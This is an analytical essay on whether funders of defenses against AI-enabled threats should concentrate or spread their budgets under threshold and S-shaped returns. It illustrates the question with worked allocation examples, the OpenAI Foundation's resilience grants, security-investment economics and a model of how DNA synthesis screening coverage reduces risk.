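# Minimum effective scale and threshold returns as reasons to concentrate defense spending

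## What a threshold in a defense is, and why it matters for a budget

A defense against an AI-enabled threat is anything that makes it harder to use AI to do damage, or that limits the damage afterwards. Examples include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, protective masks, repairs to insecure software, labels on AI-generated images and the safeguards that developers build into AI models. The governments, companies and charitable foundations that pay for these defenses usually can't afford all of them, so they have to choose between spreading a budget over many and concentrating it on a few.

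Suppose a funder has $100 million and is considering five defenses. Each would cost $100 million to build in full, and all five would be equally valuable once complete. The funder can complete one of them or give $20 million to each. The better plan depends on how much of a defense's full benefit the first $20 million provides. If it provides a fifth, the two plans tie. If it provides half, five partial defenses yield two and a half times as much benefit as one complete defense. If it provides only a twenty-fifth, they yield a fifth as much.

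Here, the benefit of a defense is the harm it can be expected to prevent. Its returns curve shows that benefit at each level of spending or coverage, where coverage is the share of providers, people, networks or systems the defense reaches. The case for concentrating a budget depends almost entirely on the shape of these curves.

### Four shapes of returns

Returns are concave, or diminishing, when each extra dollar adds less than the one before. On a cold night, for example, the first blanket lets you sleep instead of shivering, but you would barely notice the fifth. Formally, a curve is concave if, for any two sums of money, the benefit of their average is at least the average of their benefits.

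Returns are convex, or increasing, when each extra dollar adds more benefit than the one before. A telephone network is the usual example. Two telephones allow one connection, five allow ten, and ten allow forty-five, so the tenth telephone adds nine connections while the second added one.

A step is the extreme case of a threshold, where all of the benefit comes at one level of spending. A passenger with three quarters of the bus fare cannot ride, and one with twice the fare can go no further than the ticket allows.

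S-shaped returns are convex at first and concave later. For example, someone learning a language to read its newspapers gets very little from the first few hundred words, a lot from the next few thousand, and not much from the rarer words after that. A defense can't prevent more than all of the harm, so its returns can't stay convex forever. If they start out convex, they must eventually level off, which gives the curve something like an S or a step shape.

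Looking for neglected problems can be the wrong strategy for a donor when returns follow an S-shaped curve, because a problem may be so neglected that another small grant leaves it on the flat part at the bottom. Much ordinary advice about giving assumes diminishing returns, so it teaches donors to seek out neglected problems, where the first dollars are supposed to go furthest.

### Threshold and minimum effective scale

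The threshold of a defense is the level of coverage or spending below which it yields little benefit and above which the benefit rises steeply. The threshold is an exact point if the benefit jumps in a single step, but if the benefit follows an S-shaped curve, the threshold is a range that two reasonable people could place somewhat differently.

Minimum effective scale is easier to pin down. It is the spending at which a defense's benefit per dollar is highest. Suppose that a share *s* of the $100 million buys the share 3*s*² − 2*s*³ of the full benefit, which is a simple S-shaped curve. It gives these values:

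| Spending on one defense | Share of its full benefit | Benefit per $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10.4% | 5.2 points |
| $50 million | 50% | 10 points |
| $75 million | 84.4% | 11.3 points |
| $100 million | 100% | 10 points |

The curve is steepest at $50 million, but benefit per dollar keeps rising until $75 million, because up to that point each new dollar adds more than the average of the dollars before it. The minimum effective scale is therefore $75 million. A funder who splits the money five ways, with $20 million for each defense, gets about 52% of the benefit of one complete defense, but splitting it in two loses nothing, since two defenses at $50 million each do as well as one at $100 million. Pooling money in fewer defenses therefore achieves more when each would otherwise get well below the minimum effective scale, but it may not when each would get only a little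 less than that.

The other shapes are limiting cases of the definition. On a step, the minimum effective scale is the threshold itself. On a curve that is convex all the way to full funding, the minimum effective scale is full funding. On a curve that is concave from the first dollar, benefit per dollar is highest at the start, so no grant is too small and there is no case for pooling.

Readers can easily mistake three other things for a threshold of this sort. One is a fixed start-up cost, the sum that someone must pay before a project does anything. For example, a laboratory has to buy a sequencing machine before it can read its first sample. If the start-up cost is *F* and every later dollar yields a constant benefit *b*, then benefit per dollar at spending *x* is *b*(1 − *F*/*x*), which rises until the project runs out of useful work. A start-up cost is therefore a reason to pool money,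 but only until somebody has paid it. A coverage threshold may lie at a much higher level of spending, since a program can have staff, equipment and years of output and still reach too few people or firms to do much good.

Minimum effective scale is different from what economists call "minimum efficient scale," the output at which a producer's average cost stops falling. A factory may reach minimum efficient scale, making air filters at the lowest possible cost per filter, while the filters are in too few buildings to slow an outbreak. The defense is then still below its minimum effective scale.

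A weakest-link defense, in which the least protected point decides the outcome, also has a threshold of a kind, but money within it should be spread out. Good locks on four of a warehouse's five doors do nothing against a thief who tries all five, so the threshold for the warehouse as a whole is full coverage, whereas an ordinary threshold at, say, 70% coverage leaves room for gaps. The owner should always spend on the weakest door until all the doors are equally strong. If the funder's five defenses were really five doors to one warehouse, completing one of them would be the worst plan available.

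### From dollars to coverage, and from coverage to risk

The phrase "returns curve" can refer to two curves, which people often confuse. The first shows how much coverage a funder's money buys, measured by the number of firms, people or machines the defense covers. The second shows how much harm a given level of coverage prevents, which is what the funder cares about.

The standard example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each requested sequence, and often the customer, for signs that someone wants to build a dangerous pathogen. A customer refused by one company can try another that does not screen, so screening at a few companies may do little to stop a determined buyer.

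That reasoning, if the evidence bears it out, puts a threshold in the second curve but doesn't settle the shape of the first. Suppose screening achieves little until it reaches companies with 90% of the market. If a handful of large companies hold that share and would join for the price of some software and a few meetings, a modest grant is enough to reach the threshold. But if the last companies needed are small, scattered abroad and unwilling, reaching it could cost more than any one funder has. A law that binds every company would put a step in the first curve, whatever the shape of the second, because money spent on winning it would buy no coverage until the law passed, and then nearly all the coverage at once.

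The curve from spending to coverage and the curve from coverage to risk can cancel. Encrypted messaging protects a conversation only if both people use it, so when half the population has it, about a quarter of conversations are protected. In general, a coverage of *c* protects *c*² of conversations, which is a convex curve. Now suppose that willing users cost little to sign up and reluctant ones cost a lot, so that a quarter of the full budget reaches half the population and coverage grows as the square root of spending. The share of conversations protected then equals the share of the budget spent, and risk falls linearly with spending. A funder who looked only at how coverage affects risk would concentrate the money for no gain.

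Let *C*(*x*) be the coverage that *x* dollars buy and *R*(*c*) the risk that coverage *c* removes. The benefit is *B*(*x*) = *R*(*C*(*x*)), and its second derivative is *R*″(*C*)·(*C*′)² + *R*′(*C*)·*C*″. Convex returns to coverage make the first term positive, and rising costs of reaching people make the second negative. Returns to spending increase only if the first term is larger in magnitude, which cannot be determined from the shape of *R* alone.

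A true step is a partial exception. If coverage brings no benefit below 90% and the full benefit above it, the benefit will jump once spending is enough to reach 90%, however smoothly cost rises with coverage. How much the funder must spend to get there depends on the cost curve and on how much coverage already exists. A funder who arrives when others have brought coverage to 85% needs to add much less than the first donor did, and may face no threshold large enough to matter.

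### A foundation with this choice to make

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing cited in a New York Times report, which Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year.

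The OpenAI Foundation's spending has since grown quickly. In March, its board chair, Bret Taylor (2026), announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, community programs and AI resilience, its term for work on the new risks that more capable AI brings. Taylor listed three areas for resilience. By about June, Wojciech Zaremba listed four in *Resilience in the age of AI*: bio-resilience against engineered pandemics, cyber-resilience for critical systems, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation was then finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba also gave a much larger figure, $25 billion, for resilience and life sciences together over "the years ahead".

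Later announcements give totals but little detail. In late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's front page still linked to Zaremba's post as the latest on resilience. In December, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million across all its programs. A separate $1 billion for cyber defense comes from OpenAI the company. *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that this money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants defenders to use it up within six months. The credit can't be spent on masks or DNA screening, so it isn't part of the decision a funder with cash has to make.

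The $130 million in cash could be concentrated or spread out. Zaremba does not say how it divides among the four areas, but an even split would give each about $32 million. He describes bio-resilience alone as including limits on access to dangerous materials, early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Splitting that area's share equally among the five would give each roughly $6.5 million. Whether that is a sensible first grant or too small to matter depends on how the returns on each item change with spending, and the pattern may differ between air cleaning and outbreak detection.

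In other programs, the Foundation has both spread money across many groups and concentrated it in one. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. The Foundation's largest grant up to September, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*, was $100 million to a coalition that widens access to hepatitis C treatment. Neither approach is obviously a mistake. Small grants to local groups may well have concave returns, since each group serves its own town and needs nothing from the others.

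In biosecurity there is a respectable argument for spreading money across several defenses. The research organization RAND warns, as Hindustan Times reported in *Silicon meets DNA*, that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, and it recommends several layers, from limits on access to deterrence and response. Whether several thin layers work better than one complete layer again depends on the curve. Suppose that a complete layer stops half of all attempts, that layers fail independently, and that an attacker must get past all of them. If a fifth of the cost of a layer buys half of its benefit, each of five thin layers stops a quarter of attempts, and together they stop about 76%, compared with 50% for one complete layer at the same total cost. On the S-shaped curve in the table above, each thin layer stops about 5%, and the five together stop about 23%,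 less than half as many as the complete layer.

The size of the budget matters as much as the shape of the curve. If a typical defense had a minimum effective scale of $75 million, $130 million would pay for one and leave $55 million over. Half of the $25 billion would pay for more than 160, and a funder with that much could cover every item on Zaremba's list properly. Something other than money would then be scarce. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

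## The argument from thresholds to concentrated spending

The argument for concentrating a defense budget has six premises:

1. Up to some threshold, each extra bit of coverage prevents more harm than the one before.
2. The same holds for money. Up to some level of spending, each extra dollar prevents more harm than the one before.
3. The budget is too small to carry every defense past its threshold.
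4. The benefits of different defenses add up, so the harm that one defense prevents doesn't depend on which others exist.
5. The funder knows roughly where each threshold lies.
6. Nobody else will make up the difference if the funder leaves a defense short.

The conclusion is that the funder should pick a few defenses, fund each fully or almost fully, and give the others nothing.

The premise about coverage gives the argument most of its intuitive appeal, but the conclusion depends on the premise about money. The rising cost of reaching the last firms or people can cancel out increasing returns to coverage. A high start-up cost can justify pooling money even without increasing returns to coverage, so someone could reject the premise about coverage and still accept the conclusion.

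The argument depends on the premise of scarcity, so it applies to a foundation that can afford only a few of the defenses on its list but not to a government that can afford all of them.

If the benefits of defenses are additive, the funder can value each one separately and sum the results. Additivity fails if attackers who meet one defense switch to a target without one, or if several threats tend to arrive together. It also fails for successive layers against the same attack, because a second complete layer can stop only what got through the first.

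The premises about knowledge and about other funders are needed to apply the curve to an actual grant. A funder who misjudges the threshold may concentrate the money and still fall short. One who overlooks another donor's plans may pay for something that would have happened anyway.

The argument also assumes, though the list omits it, that the funder wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible and doesn't mind how the remaining harm is distributed. Paying for two defenses out of five leaves no defense against the other three threats. Some people would give up a little expected benefit to avoid that, and they could accept all six premises and still spread the money somewhat more than the argument recommends.

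### When returns only increase

The argument is simplest when every defense has convex returns over the whole range the budget can reach. The best plan is then to spend the whole budget on one defense.

To see why, suppose that two defenses, A and B, both receive money, and that the next dollar would do at least as much good at A as at B. If the funder moves one dollar from B to A, B loses its last dollar, which under increasing returns did no more good than its next one would have. So A gains at least as much as B loses. The move also makes A's next dollar more productive and B's less, so the same reasoning applies to each further dollar until B has nothing left. With more than two defenses, the funder can repeat this with any two that still have money until only one does.

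The procedure can pick the wrong recipient, because all the money goes to whichever defense is ahead at the start. To find the best one, write *f*ᵢ(*x*) for the benefit of defense *i* at spending *x*, with no benefit at zero spending, and *T* for the budget. A convex curve that starts at zero lies on or below the straight line from the origin to its value at *T*, so *f*ᵢ(*xᵢ*) ≤ (*xᵢ*/*T*)·*f*ᵢ(*T*). The total benefit across all defenses is therefore at most a weighted sum of the values *f*ᵢ(*T*), and because the weights add up to no more than one, it can't exceed the largest of those values. The funder should compare what each defense would achieve with the entire budget and give all of it to the one that would achieve the most.

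Suppose a defense costs $100 million to complete, and spending a smaller sum of *x* million dollars provides (*x*/100)² of its full benefit. Completing one such defense then provides five times as much benefit as spending $20 million on each of five.

This proof holds only when the budget is too small to push any defense past the steepening part of its curve. With a large enough budget, returns start to diminish, and giving everything to one defense becomes wasteful.

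### When returns increase and then level off

A good deal of the mathematics for dividing a budget among S-shaped curves comes from work on other problems. Srivastava and Bullo (2011), in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, studied how a guard should divide a fixed shift among feeds from many security cameras. Psychologists have found that a person's chance of judging a scene correctly follows an S-shaped curve as viewing time increases. A glance is nearly useless, a longer look helps a lot, and further viewing adds little. A funder dividing dollars among defenses faces the same problem, and health authorities face a version of it when they have too few vaccine doses for every town.

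Srivastava and Bullo concluded that each feed should get either no time or more than a critical amount. The critical amount is at or beyond the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten. For *N* identical items and a budget *T*, their rule is to fund *m* of the items equally, at *T*/*m* each, choosing the *m* between 1 and *N* that makes *m*·*f*(*T*/*m*) largest.

Most of this follows from the same dollar-moving argument as before. If two funded defenses are both on the steepening part of their curves, moving money from one to the other improves the total, so the best allocation leaves at most one defense there. On the flattening part, moving a dollar to the defense with the higher marginal return lowers that return, so moving money helps only until the marginal returns are equal. For identical curves, this means equal spending.

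Srivastava and Bullo also rule out the single leftover defense on the steepening part of the curve, but their proof goes slightly too far. They test each item as though giving it more time took none from the others, whereas under a fixed budget every dollar added to one defense comes out of another. Suppose the squared curve above goes flat once the defense is complete at $100 million, and the funder has $150 million. Two defenses at $75 million each yield 1.125 times the benefit of a complete defense. Completing one and giving the remaining $50 million to another yields 1.25 times. Rounding off the corner at $100 million to make the curve smooth doesn't change the ranking. The equal-split rule is therefore reliable when the curve flattens gradually, but a funder whose defenses have a hard ceiling should also consider completing as many as possible and putting the remainder into one more.

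### A budget of $100 million and five defenses

Suppose there are five identical defenses, and that spending *x* million dollars on one of them buys the share

*f*(*x*) = *x*⁴ / (*x*⁴ + 40⁴)

of its full benefit. The curve reaches one half at $40 million. It is nearly flat at first, is steepest at about $35 million and gets close to its ceiling at $100 million. Compare it with *g*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 40), which also reaches one half at $40 million but has diminishing returns from the first dollar. The table shows what a budget of $100 million achieves on each curve, where a total of 1 equals the benefit of one complete defense.

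| Defenses funded | Spending on each | Total with S-shaped returns | Total with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 2 | $50 million | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 3 | $33.3 million | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| 4 | $25 million | 0.53 | 1.54 |
| 5 | $20 million | 0.29 | 1.67 |

With S-shaped returns, the funder should choose two defenses, which together yield almost five times as much as funding all five at $20 million each. Funding only one is also worse than funding two, because the first $50 million achieves 71% of a defense's benefit and the second $50 million adds only 27 percentage points. With diminishing returns, each additional defense increases the total, and funding all five yields more than twice as much as funding one.

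Benefit per dollar helps explain the best number of defenses to fund. On the S-shaped curve, it is *x*³/(*x*⁴ + 40⁴), which is greatest when *x*⁴ is three times 40⁴, or at about $53 million. This is the minimum effective scale, where a defense provides three quarters of its full benefit. Two defenses at $50 million each are close to this scale, while three at $33 million each are well below it.

We can use the same figure to check the answer. Each of the five defenses returns at most about 1.42% of its full benefit per million dollars, whatever the amount spent on it. So $100 million can buy at most about 1.425 complete defenses, however the funder divides it. Splitting the money equally between two defenses buys 1.419, just under that limit.

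How much the funder loses by spreading depends heavily on how steep the S is. With an exponent of 2 instead of 4, the curve is still S-shaped and reaches one half at $40 million, but it rises more gently. Funding three defenses then gives the highest total benefit, 1.23, just ahead of 1.22 for two. Funding all five at $20 million each yields 1.00, so spreading thinly loses a fifth of the achievable benefit, compared with four fifths when the exponent is 4. An advocate of concentration therefore has to show that a defense has steeply increasing returns at first, not just increasing ones.

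Increasing returns also make some gambles attractive. A donor who spends $20 million alone can buy about 6% of one defense on the sharper curve. If five such donors pool their money and draw lots for who decides how to spend the $100 million, each has a one-in-five chance of buying 1.42 defenses. The expected value is 0.28 of a defense each, nearly five times what each could achieve alone. Donor lotteries already work this way, although their usual purpose is to spare small donors the effort of researching where to give.

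### Why the usual rules for giving fail

Many donors follow the rule of giving each dollar in turn to whatever would do the most good with it. When returns diminish, this rule leads to the best allocation, even without a plan for the whole budget. A defense's first dollars are always its most productive, so a donor never has to accept a poor return now to reach a better one later.

With S-shaped returns, the same rule can fail badly. Suppose a funder can choose between one of the S-shaped defenses above and an alternative whose benefit is 0.3·*x*/(*x* + 40). The alternative can never provide more than 30% of the benefit of a complete S-shaped defense, but its first dollar does some good, while the first dollar spent on the S-shaped defense does essentially none. A funder who allocates $50 million one dollar at a time therefore puts it all into the alternative and gets a benefit of 0.17, when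 the S-shaped defense would have given 0.71. A bigger budget doesn't help, because the alternative's marginal return never falls to zero, so the funder never switches.

A defense planner who always funds whatever adds the most immediate capability will reach an allocation that small shifts in spending can't improve, but a large shift may lead to a much better one.

A funder has to choose which defenses to support by comparing their total benefits, or their benefit per dollar at full scale. Marginal returns are still useful for dividing money among the chosen defenses. Among those already past their inflection points, each dollar should go where it does the most good, so the best division makes their marginal returns equal.

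Advice to fund what others neglect goes wrong for a related reason. The usual justification assumes that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, *x*. If solving the whole problem would be worth *S*, and *t* measures how easily effort produces progress on it, then progress is worth *S*·*t*·ln(*x*) and the marginal dollar is worth *S*·*t*/*x*. An otherwise identical problem with a tenth of the funding therefore offers ten times the return on the next dollar. But the factor 1/*x* comes from the logarithm, so this result holds only where returns diminish.

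On the S-shaped curve from the example, an extra dollar does about 17 times as much good for a defense that already has $35 million as for one that has $10 million. It also does more good for a defense that has $80 million and is nearly complete than for the one with $10 million. Whether neglect is a reason to fund a defense depends on how much the funder can give. The $10 million defense is the worst of the three choices for a small donor, but it may be the best for a funder who can add the $43 million needed to bring it to its minimum effective scale.

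A better rule for this setting is to evaluate each candidate defense at full scale. The funder estimates how much harm it would prevent at that scale, multiplies by the chance that the project gets that far, and divides by the cost of finding out whether it will. The funder then ranks the candidates by the result and pays for each in full, starting from the top, until the money runs out. Early-stage investors reason similarly about new companies, asking how large a company could become before asking what the next dollar would buy.

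### How the best set changes with the budget

Concentrating spending usually still means funding more than one defense. With the five identical defenses, the best number to fund is roughly the budget divided by $53 million. The funder should support one defense with a budget up to about $77 million, two up to $131 million, three up to $184 million, four up to $236 million, and all five above that. A funder with $1 billion and fifty such defenses would fund nineteen, which most people would call a diversified portfolio, and give nothing to the other 31.

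At each of these points, the best plan changes suddenly. A $77 million budget all goes to one defense, but a $78 million budget is split into $39 million for each of two, so a budget increase of about one percent cuts the first defense's grant by about half. If the curves were concave, the extra million would give each defense a little more. A foundation whose budget grows from year to year may find the sudden change awkward to carry out if it has already promised one grantee the full amount.

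When the defenses differ, a larger budget can remove one from the best set to fund. Suppose three defenses have step-shaped returns, so each prevents no harm until it is fully funded. Defense A costs $60 million and prevents 60 units of harm. Defenses B and C each cost $50 million and prevent 45 units.

| Budget | Best set | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | A | 60 |
| $100 million | B and C | 90 |
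| $110 million | A and B | 105 |
| $160 million | A, B and C | 150 |

Defense A has the highest benefit per dollar of the three, but the best plan for $100 million excludes it because the $40 million left after buying it would be too little to buy another defense. At $110 million, the best plan includes it again. A funder therefore can't assume that the best plan for a small budget is the first stage of the best plan for a large one.

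The step-shaped case is known as the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose which items to carry under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Udell and Boyd (2014) showed in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that maximizing a sum of S-shaped curves is also NP-hard in general. According to the summary of their working draft, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. In *Knapsack problems with sigmoid utilities*, Srivastava and Bullo (2014) found that versions in which the planner must assign tasks as well as divide resources are computationally hard too.

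The computation is much less of an obstacle for a real funder than these results might suggest. Ten defenses have only 1,024 possible subsets, and a laptop can check them all. Udell and Boyd also found that problems with few constraints are usually easy in practice, and a funder with a single budget has just one constraint. In an auction problem with 36 goods, their method reached the target accuracy after solving 17 simpler problems. Nearly every bid in the solution was either at its minimum or on the flattening part of its curve. Udell and Boyd consider this typical of allocation problems, because the steep part of an S-shaped curve gives the most for the money, so it makes sense to use all of it or none.

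They also put a limit on the error of a simple method. Suppose the funder assumes that any fraction of a defense can be bought at that defense's best benefit per dollar, and funds defenses in order of that ratio. With one budget, only one defense ends up partly funded, so the error is at most the gap between the assumed and true curves for a single defense. That is a small part of the total for a funder who supports twenty defenses, but it may be most of the total for one who can afford only one or two. Srivastava and Bullo describe a safeguard for the step-shaped case, which is to compare the defenses chosen this way with the first one that didn't fit, and fund whichever option is worth more. This always secures at least half of the best possible total, provided each defense fits within the budget on its own. In the $100 million example, a funder using this safeguard chooses A and prevents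 60 units when 90 were possible.

So small funders have the most to gain from choosing well and can most easily check every option. But they still need to know how each option's returns change with spending, and no algorithm provides that information.

### All or nothing in the economics of security

Economists who study spending on computer security have examined the same contrast between smooth and sudden returns. The standard model, from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), is used to calculate how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, *v* the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance that it succeeds if the firm spends an additional *z*. The firm chooses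 *z* to maximize [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]·*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar spent lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The best level of spending then starts from zero and changes gradually. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is *S* = *v*/(0.00001·*z* + 1), where *v* is the chance with no spending and *z* is the amount spent in dollars, and the potential loss *L* is $400,000. The firm should spend nothing while *v* is below 25%, about $2,000 when it is 26% and about $41,000 when it is 50%.

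Suppose *L* stays at $400,000 but security spending follows the S-shaped curve from the five-defense example, in thousands of dollars instead of millions, so that $40,000 removes half of the vulnerability. The firm should spend nothing until its vulnerability, *v*, reaches about 17.5%, and then spend about $53,000 at once. Below that level, even the most efficient amount of security costs more than the loss it prevents. Above it, spending rises gradually again. If returns increased all the way to complete protection, the firm would jump from no spending to full protection.

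Srivastava and Bullo prove a general version of this result. If each unit of resource carries a penalty, the best amount to use falls as the penalty rises, until at a critical penalty it drops straight to zero. For a funder, the penalty on a dollar is the good it could do elsewhere. A slight change in the estimate for a borderline defense can therefore move its grant from nothing to $53 million. A slight error does little harm, because the two grants are almost equally good at the border. A large error does a lot of harm, since the funder may then pass over an excellent defense or put tens of millions into a poor one.

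The model is best known for Gordon and Loeb's result that, for two families of breach functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it expects without the investment. The limit does not hold for all breach functions. In the S-shaped example, the firm spends 75% of its expected loss at the jump. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, notes that the first counterexamples replaced the assumption of diminishing returns with logistic and other curves. He then found a counterexample that keeps the original assumptions and in which the firm should spend up to 50% of its expected loss, and showed that relaxing a minor smoothness condition allows levels close to 100%.

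Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that the firm already has some security in place, so new spending involves no fixed costs and doesn't come in lumps. They also exclude catastrophic losses, and mention the protection of national and public assets as a case the model isn't meant to cover. Defenses against engineered pandemics fall outside the model on both counts. Their work therefore gives no reason to think that returns on such defenses diminish from the first dollar, since diminishing returns are an assumption of the model.

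Huang and Behara (2013), in *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks*, study a case closer to that of a funder with too little money. In their model, a firm with a fixed budget faces two classes of attack at once, targeted attacks aimed at it in particular and opportunistic attacks aimed at anybody. They find that when the budget is limited, the firm does best to spend most or all of it against one class. Targeted attacks deserve priority when the firm's systems are highly connected and fairly open, and when the potential loss is large compared with the budget.

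That result supports the argument for concentration, but it comes from a model. Huang and Behara derive their breach probabilities from the theory of scale-free networks, in which a few machines have many connections and most have few. A firm whose defenses worked differently might get different advice. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007) reports that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the older model, but the school employs both of that model's inventors and gives no details of the tests. Willemson, however, sees no reason to assume that any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families describes how spending reduces vulnerability in a real system. He thinks the main task is to find functions that do, which will differ from one application to the next.

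## DNA synthesis screening: how much coverage is enough?

DNA synthesis screening is one of the few defenses whose returns curve anyone has tried to estimate. People who fund work on it have modeled how much risk it removes at each level of coverage.

Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how DNA makers like his company screen orders. They compare the ordered sequence with known pathogens and toxins. If part of it looks dangerous, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They need both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while a stranger with no laboratory probably doesn't.

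Many large companies already screen voluntarily. In 2009 a group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members commit to a common procedure. Gammack calls this largely an honor system and doubts that it can work when "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work." On that view, screening is a weakest-link defense, only as strong as the least careful provider. Screening by 99% of companies would protect no better than screening by 10%, and a funder who couldn't get every company in the world to screen would do better to spend the money on something else.

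### The case for 80%

The main challenge to the weakest-link view comes from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). It argues that screening can remove much of the risk once about 80% of companies do it.

Their argument rests on a model that they built in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for more than 25 years. It is a Markov chain, meaning a set of situations with a fixed probability of moving from each one to the next. The model follows one attacker who wants to buy dangerous DNA:

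1. Before the attacker orders anything, fear of getting caught may put them off, or the police may stop them.
2. An attacker who goes ahead chooses a provider. They get the DNA if they have identified a provider that doesn't screen, if they happen to pick one by chance, or if they pick one that screens but misses the order.
3. A provider that catches the order may report the attacker to the police.
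4. An attacker who meets a refusal, but whom neither the police nor discouragement has stopped, tries again.

The Sentinel Bio team ran the model with different levels of coverage, screening effectiveness, deterrence, and chance that the police catch the attacker. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference to risk. Once coverage passed 50–60%, risk began to fall quickly. The team concluded that 70–80% coverage would reduce risk meaningfully, and wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

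According to a footnote in the guide, 80% is a target, and nothing special happens at exactly that level. Coverage of 75% would be much better than 30%, and 85% would be better still. So the authors make the weaker claim that returns increase over a range, rather than jumping at 80%.

They also require that 90 percent of providers recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests and that attackers cannot easily tell which providers might let an order through. In the model, failure on any one of coverage, effectiveness or secrecy is enough to let the attacker succeed.

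It is hard to judge how far to rely on the curve. The guide describes the steps but doesn't list the probabilities behind them, and the model is available only on request. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA ordered by mail and leaves out other routes to a pathogen. Sentinel Bio also funds screening work, including a company that develops screening tools, and the guide invites readers to apply for its money. The authors know the field well, but they have already chosen screening, which a foundation should take into account when comparing it with other defenses.

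### Why retrying makes the curve bend

A much simpler model shows why coverage might have increasing returns. Its numbers are only an illustration and don't come from Sentinel Bio.

Suppose that an attacker picks a provider at random. A share *c* of providers screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability *e*, so the attempt fails with probability *c*·*e*. After each failure there is a probability *q* that the attacker stops for good, because they lose heart or the police find them. Otherwise they pick again. If *P* is the chance that the attacker eventually gets the DNA, then

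*P* = (1 − *c*·*e*) + *c*·*e*·(1 − *q*)·*P*

The first term is the chance of succeeding on this attempt. The second is the chance of failing, carrying on and succeeding later. Solving for *P* gives the share of the risk that screening removes:

1 − *P* = *q*·*c*·*e* / (1 − *c*·*e*·(1 − *q*))

The table sets *e* at 0.9 and compares attackers who usually try again with attackers who always stop after one refusal.

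| Coverage | Risk removed if 30% stop after each refusal | Risk removed if all stop after the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 80% | 44% | 72% |
| 100% | 73% | 90% |

Each added point of coverage removes more risk than the one before only because refused attackers can try another provider. If one refusal always ended the attempt, risk would fall in a straight line as coverage rose. But when attackers usually persist, low coverage does little, because most of those refused soon find a provider that doesn't screen. At high coverage, the second provider will probably refuse them too, and they may give up then. The last percentage point of coverage removes about seven times as much risk as the first.

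This curve is similar to Sentinel Bio's at low coverage but leads to a different conclusion about where to stop. It keeps getting steeper up to full coverage, so the last 20 percentage points of coverage remove more risk than the first 60. Coverage of 80% would be a natural stopping point only if something made the curve level off.

Deterring attackers before they place their first order could produce an S-shaped curve much like the one in the guide. Suppose would-be attackers abandon the plan if they think it has more than a 25% chance of failing. In the illustration, the chance of failure reaches 25% at just under 60% coverage. If most would-be attackers had limits close to 25%, the benefit would rise steeply around that level of coverage and then flatten. Sentinel Bio's model includes deterrence, but there is little evidence to calibrate it with. As IFP notes, there is no known case of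 anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so there is no record of how such people weigh their chances.

Under the formula, risk can also be lowered without getting more providers to screen. At 50% coverage, if the chance that an attacker stops after a refusal rises from 30% to 60%, the share of risk removed rises from 20% to 33%. Raising coverage to about 70% would have the same effect, but with 200 providers that means persuading 40 more to screen. Reporting suspicious customers to the police and keeping records of orders should both make attackers more likely to stop. The open letter in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), organized by IFP and another think tank, asks Congress to require records as well as screening, partly because people are less likely to place an order they know investigators can trace.

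### Whether attackers can tell who screens

The illustration assumes strategic ambiguity, meaning that attackers can't tell which providers screen. If all attackers could tell, screening would remove none of the risk until every provider screened, and then it would remove 73%, as in the weakest-link view. If half of them could tell, 80% coverage would remove 22% of the risk instead of 44%.

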